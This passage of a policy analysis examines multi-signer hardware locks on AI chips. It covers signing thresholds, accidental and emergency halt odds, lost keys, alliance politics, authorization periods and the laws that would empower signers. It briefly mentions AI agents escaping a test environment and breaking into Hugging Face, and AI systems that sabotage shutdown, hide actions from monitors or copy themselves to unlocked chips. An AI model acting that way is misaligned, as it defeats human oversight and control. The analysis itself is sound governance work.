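The rule also determines who has a veto. Aarne and Petrie write that a major state would want at least n − k votes so that it could block a decision alone, but it would need n − k + 1, because with n − k the other signers would still hold the k votes required. The same calculation applies to Buterin's condition that one signer have no military ties. That signer can cause a halt alone under his 3-of-3 rule, but under 7-of-10 the other signers could outvote it, so four of the ten would need to be free of military ties to give the same protection.

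If an accident keeps a signer from signing, the chip treats it as a refusal. Petrie explains that the lock has to work this way because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. Treating a silent signer as if it had signed would avoid accidental halts, but anyone could then prevent a deliberate one by knocking the signers offline.

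Suppose each signer accidentally misses 1 percent of weeks, or about one week every two years, independently of the others. Under 3-of-3, the chance that all three sign in a given week is 0.99³, or about 97 percent. The chance that they all sign every week for a year is only 21 percent, so the scheme has a 79 percent chance of at least one unintended halt a year. Under 7-of-10, a halt would require at least four signers to miss the same week. There are 210 ways to choose four signers, so the chance of this is about 210 × 0.01⁴, or two in a million per week, which is about 1 in 10,000 per year.

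Now suppose that a dangerous AI system does appear and that each signer would independently refuse to sign with probability 0.3. Under 3-of-3, the chips stop unless all three sign, so the chance of a halt is 1 − 0.7³, or 0.66. Under 7-of-10, a halt requires at least four refusals, so the chance falls to 0.35.

| Rule | Refusals that cause a halt | Signatures that keep chips running | Chance of an accidental halt in a year | Chance of a halt in an emergency |
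|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 1.5% | 22% |
| 3-of-3 | 1 | 3 | 79% | 66% |
| 6-of-10 | 5 | 6 | 0.0001% | 15% |
| 7-of-10 | 4 | 7 | 0.01% | 35% |
| 8-of-10 | 3 | 8 | 0.6% | 62% |
| 9-of-10 | 2 | 9 | 20% | 85% |
| 10-of-10 | 1 | 10 | 99% | 97% |

On these assumptions, 3-of-3 is a poor rule. A 9-of-10 rule would cause fewer accidental halts and be more likely to halt in an emergency. An 8-of-10 rule is nearly as likely as 3-of-3 to halt in an emergency, with less than a hundredth of the accident risk. Larger groups do better because they make it easier to distinguish accidental misses from deliberate refusals. Ten signers average 0.1 misses in an ordinary week and three refusals in an emergency, so a threshold of two or three missing signatures can separate the two cases. Three signers produce too few refusals for that.

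The result depends heavily on the assumed figure of 0.3. If each signer would refuse with probability 0.1, the chance of a halt in an emergency is 27 percent under 3-of-3, 7 percent under 8-of-10 and about 1 percent under 7-of-10. At 0.6, all three rules would halt more than 90 percent of the time. A large group therefore amplifies its members' inclinations, which is an advantage only if they are willing to refuse. Most institutes outside Britain and the United States have little evidence of their own and face strong pressure to sign, so 0.1 may be closer to the truth for them.

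Signers that would never refuse make an emergency halt less likely. If seven of ten signatures were required and three of the signers were companies that always signed, four of the other seven would have to refuse to cause a halt. The chance of that happening in an emergency would be 13 percent, down from 35 percent.

#### Lost and stolen keys

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research used a 3-of-3 rule for an online election, with three trustees each holding part of the key needed to decrypt the votes. One trustee lost his part, so nobody could recover the result, as Schneier reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The association had required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude to read individual votes or determine the outcome. It now requires two, and it scheduled a new election from November 21 to December 20, according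 to NDTV's *World's Top Crypto Experts Lose Key To Their Own Election*.

The change to two keys was sensible for an election. In a chip scheme, the same change would cut the chance of a halt in an emergency from 66 to 22 percent, so adding signers would make more sense. A 7-of-10 scheme could permanently lose three keys and keep running, but each loss would make a halt easier to cause. It would take four refusals with all ten keys, three after one key was lost, and one after three were lost.

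Replacing a lost key is difficult if the matching public key is part of the chip's circuits, as in Petrie's design. Manufacturers could build in spare public keys, but the treaty would have to specify who kept the matching secret keys and when they could use them. Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that a thief who stole one set could unlock only some of them. Separate keys would weaken device-independence, because signers could authorize one batch and refuse another, and one company or country might own most of the newest chips.

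### Shared failures and allied governments

Real signers would not fail independently. If all ten institutes used the same signing software, a single fault could stop them all from signing in the same week. Even if such a fault stopped four or more signers only once a century, it would add 1 percentage point to the annual risk of an accidental halt, a hundred times the 1 in 10,000 calculated for 7-of-10. Using different equipment and suppliers would therefore improve reliability more than adding an eleventh signer.

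Shared evidence has a similar effect on judgement. If every signer relied on the same British report, they would tend to sign or refuse together. If they always agreed, the chance of a halt in an emergency would be 30 percent under every rule in the table, and requiring more signatures would provide no additional check.

Political ties can also lead signers to act together. Six of the network's ten members are treaty allies of the United States. Canada, France and Britain belong to NATO, while Australia, Japan and South Korea have separate defence agreements, according to the NRC's list, *Inimicality Screened Governments via 123 Agreement and Defense Treaty/Mutual Defense Agreement*. According to Brookings' *Who are America's allies and are they paying their fair share*, the agreements date from 1949 to 1953 and remain in force.

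The United States and these six allies could together provide the seven signatures that a 7-of-10 rule requires, keeping the chips running even if the European Union, Kenya and Singapore all refused. But any four of the ten signers could stop the chips by refusing to sign, and those four could include American allies.

The other three members are not allies in the same sense. Kenya is a "major non-NATO ally", which does not commit the United States to defend it, as the Stimson Center's *Assessing American Alliances Interactive Map Guide & FAQ* (2026) explains. Singapore belongs to a 1971 arrangement with Australia, Britain, Malaysia and New Zealand whose members promise only to consult each other after an attack. The European Union has no defence treaty with Washington as a bloc, but 23 of its 27 states are in NATO.

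#### Why alliance is not control

A defence treaty gives Washington no right to direct an ally's AI institute. Erika de Wet, a professor of international law, argues in the Lieber Institute's *A Tale of Tenacity, Tensions, and Ambiguity* that the American treaties with Australia, Japan and South Korea commit each partner only to "act" against a common danger under its own constitutional procedures, not to defend the other by force. She also thinks this vagueness feeds a fear of abandonment among almost all of Washington's allies in the region. That fear gives American officials influence that the treaties do not provide.

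Allies defy the United States, at least when the consequences are small. *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (WTOP, 2026) reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, which the United States opposed. Australia, Canada, South Korea and the EU's member states, including France, also joined a statement welcoming it.

UN votes in general show the same mix of closeness and disagreement. The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Voting Practices in the United Nations for 2024* compares other countries' votes with those of the United States on 95 contested resolutions, and gives half a point when only one of the two countries abstained. The average country matched the United States 46 percent of the time. France and Australia matched it 72 percent of the time, and a table from the report at the Jewish Virtual Library gives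 74 percent for Canada and 77 percent for Britain.

These rates also change with American policy. France's was between 56 and 60 percent from 2018 to 2020, during Trump's first term, and had reached 75 percent by 2022. The 2024 rates may therefore overstate the allies' agreement with the present administration. But a UN vote has far milder consequences for an ally than a refusal that stopped American data centres would.

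New Zealand faced heavier consequences in the 1980s, when it refused to let American warships with nuclear weapons or nuclear propulsion enter its ports. In 1986 the United States suspended its obligations to New Zealand under their defence treaty, although some defence cooperation continued. An ally can therefore refuse the United States and survive, but Washington may punish it. South Korea would take a greater risk than New Zealand did, because it faces a nuclear-armed neighbour.

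France would be the ally most likely to break with the other six. It depends less on American protection than they do, and as an EU member it has a second source of influence in the network because it can lobby the European Commission, which holds the EU's seat, though it does not control the Commission's decision. Under a 7-of-10 rule, if France and the Commission both refused to sign, two more refusals would be enough to halt the chips. The United States and its other allies would have only six signatures, so they would need Kenya or Singapore to sign to keep the chips running.

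Even with the same institutes, keys and signing rule, the chance of a halt depends heavily on whether the allies decide independently. Suppose that Washington signs during an emergency and that the EU, Kenya and Singapore all refuse. A refusal by any one of the six allies would then cause a halt. If each ally had a 10 percent chance of refusing and they decided separately, the chance of at least one refusal would be 47 percent. If they consulted and always acted together, it would be 10 percent.

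### Comparing sets of signers

The table compares five arrangements. The first uses three institutes under Buterin's 3-of-3 rule. The next two use all ten members of the network. The last two combine four national institutes with three bodies that a treaty would have to create: an international organisation with its own testers, a scientific panel similar to the UN's, and a board of senior judges from several countries.

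| Signers and rule | Who could cause a halt | Who could block a halt by signing | Government that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, UK and Japanese institutes, 3-of-3 | Any one of them | Only all three together | United States, which could halt alone and has leverage over the other two |
| All ten network members, 7-of-10 | Any four | Any seven, including the US and its six treaty allies | United States, if all six allies follow it |
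| All ten network members, 8-of-10 | Any three, including the EU, Kenya and Singapore together | Any eight, so the US and its allies would need one more | United States, but it could not block a halt with its allies alone |
| US, UK, Japanese and Singaporean institutes plus three other bodies, 5-of-7 | Any three | Any five, so the US, Britain and Japan would need two more | United States, with less weight than in the network |
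| The same seven in two groups, with 3 of the 4 institutes and 2 of the 3 other bodies required | Any two institutes or any two other bodies | Three institutes and two other bodies together | United States, but it could not block a halt through institutes alone |

With three institutes, a halt is very hard to block and far too easy to cause. A British minister in a trade dispute could stop every covered chip, and so could the loss of a signing key in Tokyo. Replacing the US institute with Canada's or Singapore's would prevent Washington from causing a halt alone, but the US government would be very unlikely to accept an authorization system for its chips in which it held no signing key.

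Using all ten members has the practical advantage that the network already exists. Washington would probably prefer a 7-of-10 rule, because it could block a halt as long as its allies stayed loyal. An 8-of-10 rule would remove that power, but it would let the EU, Kenya and Singapore together stop American data centres. The 7-of-10 rule would protect the world less well against an American government that wanted to keep its chips running through an emergency.

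Giving states different numbers of votes, an option Aarne and Petrie mention, would not solve the problem. If votes were proportional to each country's share of AI compute, the United States would have about 72 percent of them, enough to keep the chips running on its own under a 70 percent rule. An equal vote for Kenya is hard to justify by the number of chips it hosts, but a catastrophe would not affect countries in proportion to the chips they host.

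The mixed 5-of-7 rule performs about as well as 7-of-10 in an emergency, with a 35 percent chance of a halt under the earlier assumptions. Its accident risk is higher but still low, at about 1 in 570 a year. It depends less on the alliances, since Washington, London and Tokyo would need two signatures from outside their group. If Beijing joined, a Chinese institution could replace one of the signers and would have one of the seven votes, with no veto.

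The two-group rule resists pressure on governments better, because four institutes that gave in to it could not keep the chips running by themselves. It raises the chance of a halt in an emergency to 49 percent and the risk of an accidental halt to 4.5 percent a year. But it lets any two of the new bodies stop the world's AI industry without any government's consent. Parliaments would have good grounds to object, because the judges and scientists are unelected. The 5-of-7 rule also lets the new bodies force a halt on their own, but only if all three agree.

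Other kinds of signers would have their own dependencies. An international organisation needs a host country and money, and the governments that contribute most of its budget can threaten to stop paying. It would be more independent if many states paid fixed shares several years in advance. The main difficulty is that none of the three bodies exists. The UN panel is the closest existing body, but the United States voted against it, so a mixed set of signers would take much longer to agree on than the network's ten members.

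### How long an authorization lasts

Published designs propose very different periods. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, and Buterin suggests a week. Aarne and Petrie suggest one month for the first versions of their rules and three months in a basic later configuration, with shorter periods if AI development speeds up. The updates in Aarne and Petrie's design mainly keep chips on the latest rules, so a delay of several weeks matters less than it would to signers trying to stop an AI system that had escaped human control.

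Making authorizations last four weeks instead of one would cut the number of deadlines from 52 a year to 13. If each signer still missed 1 percent of deadlines, the chance of an accidental halt in a year would fall from 79 to 32 percent under 3-of-3, and from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 38,000 under 7-of-10. The signers would also have longer to repair a broken connection before each deadline. However, a deliberate halt would take longer, because chips keep running until their current authorization expires. If an emergency began at a random moment, the wait would average two weeks instead of three and a half days, and could last four weeks instead of one.

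A long authorization would not protect against a long interruption. Even on a four-week schedule, at least one deadline would have fallen during the US government shutdown of 2025.

Signers could make accidental halts less likely by renewing long authorizations early. If they signed a new four-week authorization every week, chips would always have at least three weeks of authorization left, and would halt by accident only if signing failed four weeks in a row. With two-week authorizations renewed every week, two failures in a row would be enough. The table shows these schedules under the 3-of-3 rule.

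| Schedule | Chance of an accidental halt in a year, 3-of-3 | Wait between an emergency and the halt |
|---|---|---|
| One week, renewed weekly | 79% | Up to 7 days |
| Two weeks, renewed weekly | 4% | 7 to 14 days |
| Four weeks, renewed every four weeks | 32% | Up to 28 days |
| Four weeks, renewed weekly | 0.004% | 21 to 28 days |

Early renewal would help less in practice than calculated, because the calculation treats each week's failures as independent, and a signer that has lost its key will miss the next week too. Early renewal works well against brief faults, such as a power cut or a sick official, while a larger group of signers protects against long ones. An 8-of-10 or 5-of-7 scheme already has few accidental failures and could keep the one-week period, but a scheme with only three signers would need the extra time.

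*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes a similar buffer for chip owners, letting a chip store several licences in advance. Stored licences would delay a halt just as longer ones would, because the signers cannot revoke them. The signers would therefore have to limit how many future weeks they signed at once.

The wait would matter most for fast-moving dangers. During three or four weeks, an AI system outside human control could copy itself to chips without the lock, and its developer could finish a training run that the signers wanted to stop. Owners would know exactly when their chips would shut down and could move work onto older hardware before then. A four-week period is easier to defend if the danger is slow, such as rivals training a copy of a harmful model over several months.

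Longer authorizations also make cheating more valuable, because one secret four-week authorization for a favoured data centre would replace four weekly ones. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each secret key in a device that numbers or dates everything it signs and does not produce two conflicting authorizations. They leave the details to further research.

Hardware can also limit how often signers issue licences. Petrie's main design can check a new licence as often as its signers like, but he also proposes backup circuits in case someone breaks the cryptography. One kind compares each licence with a secret stored in the chip, and every licence reveals part of that secret. He suggests monthly licences for these circuits because daily ones would soon reveal too much of it. A chip that combined the main design with these circuits would need a schedule that suited both.

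A short period is also easier to tolerate if a missed deadline does less damage. Aarne and Petrie describe a variant in which a chip whose rules have expired falls back on a basic list of permitted work, such as small computations or running models that authorities have already approved. An accidental halt would then interrupt research but leave most hospitals and businesses with the AI tools they use. Aarne and Petrie consider this very hard to build into early versions. The fallback would also weaken a deliberate halt, because a permitted model might be the dangerous one, and chips still at work would make it harder to reach Buterin's target of a 90 to 99 percent cut.

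Signers could also publish a signed cancellation that took effect before the current authorization expired. Chips whose owners cooperated would stop within hours. An owner who wanted to keep using the chips could disconnect them so the message never arrived, and they would run until the authorization expired.

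## Legal powers for signing and the conflict with testing

Every rule for counting signatures depends on each signer being legally able to refuse. As of December 2026, no institute has that power, not even South Korea's, which has a statute. Each government would therefore have to pass a law before its institute could hold a signing key. That law would also change how AI companies deal with the institutes, because the companies that now share unreleased models do so voluntarily.

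### What a law would have to settle

The closest existing text to a law for signers is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. It would let the secretary of homeland security order a large AI company to restrict or shut down a system after a serious incident. Such an order would affect one company, while a signer's refusal could help to stop every covered chip. But Lieu's drafters had to answer several questions that a law for signers would also raise.

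One question is who decides. The bill names the secretary, who acts through the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency and consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. That process suits a rare order, but a signer that authorizes chips every week could not repeat it 52 times a year. The signer's law would have to name one official, and a deputy, to sign in ordinary weeks. A refusal might require the vote of a small board, since one frightened or bribed director could otherwise help to stop the world's AI chips. The law would then have to say what happens if the board can't agree before the deadline.

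A law that gives an institute the power to sign must also define the evidence that justifies a refusal. An order under Lieu's Kill Switch Act requires a "covered incident", in which an AI system sabotages a shutdown, hides its abilities or actions from a monitor, kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage through conduct nobody intended, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The clause on goals could cover an agent that disobeys an instruction in any "high-stakes context". This breadth does little harm in the bill because the secretary can choose a mild response, such as suspending a few accounts. But a signer can only refuse, and under the same clause it might have to do so almost every week.

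The bill also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had escaped from a test environment, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion covers the break-in. The secretary may act only after an incident, but a signer would need grounds to act earlier, such as a finding by two institutes that a model can copy itself to other computers and evade its monitors.

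Ministers would insist on some way to overrule a signer, and the Bank of England Act 1998 offers a model that leaves a public record. The Bank normally sets interest rates without instructions, but in extreme economic circumstances the Treasury can direct it by a formal order, which lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it. Under a similar clause, a government could control about four weekly signatures before it had to win a vote. The law governing a signer would also have to forbid informal arrangements like the reporting to the White House that ABC News described at the US institute.

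The head of a signer also needs protection from dismissal. Britain's chief public auditor serves a single ten-year term and can be removed early only if both Houses of Parliament ask the monarch to do so. A parliamentary commission, rather than a minister, examines the auditor's budget. American law makes such protection harder to provide. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not shield the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal by the president. Board members had stronger protection at the time, but in 2025 the court let Trump remove members of two boards while their legal challenges continued. Congress may therefore be unable to protect the head of an American signer from dismissal by the president.

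The Kill Switch Act has no clause on compensation, although somebody has to bear the cost of a halt. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, leaving 20 million H100-equivalents idle (about the world total, by ChinaTalk's estimate) would waste $6.7 billion of computing a week, or about $350 billion a year, before counting customers' losses. A levy of $100 a year on each H100-equivalent would raise $2 billion a year. A little over three years of it would cover one accidental week, but it could not pay for a halt of the one or two years that Buterin has in mind. A law might therefore compensate owners only for mistaken halts, though that would give governments a reason never to admit a mistake. The law should also protect signers from claims for damages unless they acted in bad faith, because an institute with a $10 million budget would otherwise sign whatever companies wanted.

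Lawsuits could also undo a halt. Under Lieu's bill, a company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, and the request counts as rejected if the secretary doesn't answer within five days. The order stays in force meanwhile, and the company has 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. The two short periods add up to a week, by which time a signer would have reached its next decision anyway. A court can suspend an ordinary order just by ruling, but a halt ends only when enough signers sign. A judge would have to command an official to sign, and could do so only in the judge's own country. Under an 8-of-10 rule with exactly three refusals, one successful lawsuit in one country would restart chips everywhere. Companies would sue wherever courts were most likely to side with them, so a treaty would need to send all challenges to a single tribunal.

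Lieu's bill requires a report to Congress after each order. A long halt would need more oversight, because no unelected official should be able to help stop most of the world's AI for a year. A law could let the signer refuse for, say, six weeks, then require it to sign unless parliament voted to continue the halt. The danger might outlast parliament's support for the halt, but a halt without that support would probably not last anyway.

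### The proposals of 2026

Several American proposals would write the US institute into law, so a commerce secretary could no longer abolish it alone. *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026) describes a Senate bill under which the institute would promote voluntary standards. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Nextgov, 2026) describes a House discussion draft that would add voluntary guidance for AI models. FedScoop reported that the draft would authorize $100 million a year, ten times the institute's present budget.

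The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) has advanced further than any other bill. The House science committee approved it unanimously, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year, which its sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, called "insufficient". He proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it until the right figure became clearer.

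Obernolte's bill would give the institute a little more independence. Its director could publish evaluations at their own discretion and send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The power to publish would have given the director legal grounds to resist the June instruction to pause public reports. But the commerce secretary would appoint the director, and the bill sets no fixed term or limit on dismissal, so the secretary might dismiss a director who published against the secretary's wishes.

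Other clauses rule out signing. The director would have no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". The section would also expire five years after enactment. Expiry dates make legislators review a law, but if a signer's statute lapsed during a dispute in Congress, the chips could stop working.

The American proposals that would let officials stop or block an AI system give that power to someone other than the institute. Lieu's bill gives it to the secretary of homeland security. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would need the department's approval before releasing a system to the public, and a new board would give it scientific advice. The FRONTIER Act, described in Ripon Advance's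 *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), relies instead on independent audits and incident reports. A House Democrat's draft, described in Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, the kind of remedy Buterin preferred to a hardware lock.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that, under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch errors. It recommends using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. The centres do not depend on money from AI developers, but they already work under Defense Department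 contracts, so they would add expertise without much independence from the government. The administration is not known to have adopted the idea.

In Britain, the Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. In October 2026 the government was still struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). A few days later the AI minister, Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office announced no separate AI bill, but said it would explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill against risks that include loss of control.

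The government then proposed a new clause for that bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) says the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and impose sanctions on those that refuse. Smith complains that the clause arrived at the last stage for substantial amendments, with probably a single day for debate. The complaint is reasonable for a power this broad, and a signing law rushed through in the same way would be easier to challenge in court and to repeal.

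On November 18 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including the lack of statutory access to models and of powers to restrict or halt deployment. The committee also held that a government accountable to Parliament must decide what risk is acceptable. This is a serious argument against an independent signer, since a halt is such a decision. A compromise could again follow central banking, where the British government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate. Parliament could likewise define the danger that justifies a halt and leave the signer to judge whether that danger is present.

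| Proposal | Latest known step in 2026 | What the institute would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act, US Senate | Senators reintroduced it on February 26 | Authority to promote voluntary standards |
| Discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan, US House | Published for comment in early June | A basis in law and $100 million a year |
| AI Security and Innovation Act, US House | Committee approval on June 25 | A basis in law for five years and $20 million a year |
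| AI Kill Switch Act, US House | Introduced on July 23 | Nothing, because another department gives the orders |
| FRONTIER Act, US House | Proposed on July 23 | No known power over developers |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Unveiled on September 23 | Nothing, because a new department decides |
| Federation of American Scientists' recommendations | Published on October 9 | Nothing directly, though NIST would write criteria for access to new models |
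| Clause in the UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Proposed in mid-October, with debate expected on October 26 | Access to models, if ministers gave it the testing |

None of these proposals is known to protect an institute from political instruction. Senators of both parties expected no action on the main AI bills in September, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Twenty-six House members, seven of them Republicans, founded a caucus in November to promote bipartisan AI safety legislation, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026). American bills that have not passed when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

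### Whether developers would keep sharing models

*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute in October as treading a "delicate path" amid growing calls for regulation. Holding a signing key would make its position much more difficult. Companies can currently submit models for expert testing at little risk, because the institute can only report what it finds. If it also held a key, any model a company submitted might provide evidence for shutting down that company's data centres.

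Obernolte's bill addresses this kind of worry. It would bar federal, state, local and tribal governments from using what a developer shared with the institute to regulate that developer's related activities. A refusal to sign might well count as regulation, so an American signer could have to ignore the best evidence its government had.

Supporters of Buterin's design can answer that, with device-independent signatures, no signer could single out the company whose model caused alarm. Its rivals would have to stop in the same week, so the company would not fall behind a less honest competitor by being honest.

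Device-independence doesn't remove the loss from a halt. At $2 an hour per H100-equivalent, a company running a million of them would lose $336 million of computing a week, while one running 50,000 would lose about $17 million. Most of the direct cost would fall on the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute. They include Google, which builds some of the strongest models, and the owners of data centres that other leading developers rent. A small developer might go bankrupt sooner because it has no other income, but the largest users have the most money at stake when they decide whether to share a model.

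A signer could also hurt one company more than others by choosing which week to halt chips. A halt would do much more damage to a developer three weeks from finishing a training run than to one that had just finished. Stopping the world's chips would be an extremely expensive way to punish one company, but a company that lost its training run might still suspect that motive.

Worse, testers would tend to lose the models they most need to see. A developer that trusts its model has a reason to submit it, because good results make a mistaken halt less likely, but a developer with alarming internal results has a reason to withhold it. Signers could not treat every missing model as a warning, because a government may have withheld it, as in September 2026.

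Some companies might share test results anyway. Stanciuc notes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day. A company that wants everyone to slow down could welcome a halt that also stops its rivals. However, a chief executive gives up much less by supporting a general limit than by handing over the test results that trigger one.

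A legal duty to share models would remove much of the conflict. ABC News compares AI testing with the work of the US road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. The agency can combine these roles because it can buy the cars. Nobody sells unreleased AI models, so a tester needs either the developer's cooperation or a legal power to demand access. Britain's proposed clause might provide that power, but companies can avoid a country whose rules they dislike. Research cited by Smith found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the EU.

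### Dividing testing from signing

An institute that both tests and signs can decide faster, because the signing official can question the people who ran the experiments that morning. This matters when the deadline is days away. But the institute would probably lose evidence over time. Companies would send it fewer models, or send them later, and it might soften its findings to keep receiving the rest. Its staff would also have a reason to defend the authorizations they had already signed. As with the NSA's double role under the executive order, no outsider would be in a position to correct them.

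The institute's records would show this decline before a disaster did. Parliament could ask each year how many models the institute received before release, how many days the testers had, and how often outside researchers found dangers the institute had missed. The US institute has published its total of completed evaluations, which is a starting point for such a count.

If the institute advises and another body signs, companies deal with testers who cannot sign authorizations themselves. Sanders and Casar's bill and the Federation of American Scientists' recommendations both separate advice from decisions in this way. The separation only partly reassures companies, because they know the signer will see bad results. It also would not avoid the ban in Obernolte's bill, which covers every American government body.

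Separating the signer from the testers also makes it easier to ignore a warning. A signer close to ministers might keep signing despite several warnings, then blame the testers for being unclear. The remedy is to make the institute write down its advice every week and publish it after a few months. Anyone could then count the weeks in which the signer signed against the institute's advice. Advice that became vague, or that always matched the signer's decision, would suggest that someone was pressuring the testers. In the United States, White House aides could influence both bodies, and the two might agree every week for that reason alone.

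A foreign institute could hold the key instead. For example, the US institute might test American models while Canada's institute signed. American companies would keep their domestic testers, and no single government would control both the findings and the key. Obernolte's bill would permit this more readily than it would permit an American signer. Its ban on using shared information does not cover foreign governments, and another clause lets the director share information with similar institutes abroad, except those in adversary countries, which would exclude a Chinese signer.

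A foreign signer's weakness is that the testing government can withhold the evidence. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude from the September episode that the British institute can no longer take privileged access for granted, and a Canadian signer would be in a weaker position. The signer would notice within a week if no report came for a model already on sale, but it might never notice a missing report on a system that a company used only internally. The testing government could also exaggerate the danger of another country's model to bring about a halt that suited it. The signer could detect this only by repeating some of the tests, which is possible for open-weight models but difficult for the rest.

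As long as companies share models voluntarily, separating advice from signing is the least harmful choice, because it puts access to those models at less risk than a combined role and leaves the clearest record when it fails. It still needs a signer whom ministers can't quietly direct. A government with a legal right to examine models could reasonably combine the two jobs, since companies would find it harder to punish the tester by withholding their models. A foreign signer makes sense only under a treaty that requires the testing country to deliver its reports by a fixed date.

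Countries in a larger scheme can choose different arrangements. If Britain's institute both tested and signed while the United States separated the two jobs, the same kind of failure would be less likely to affect both countries. British testers examining the same models could also notice when American advice had become too mild.
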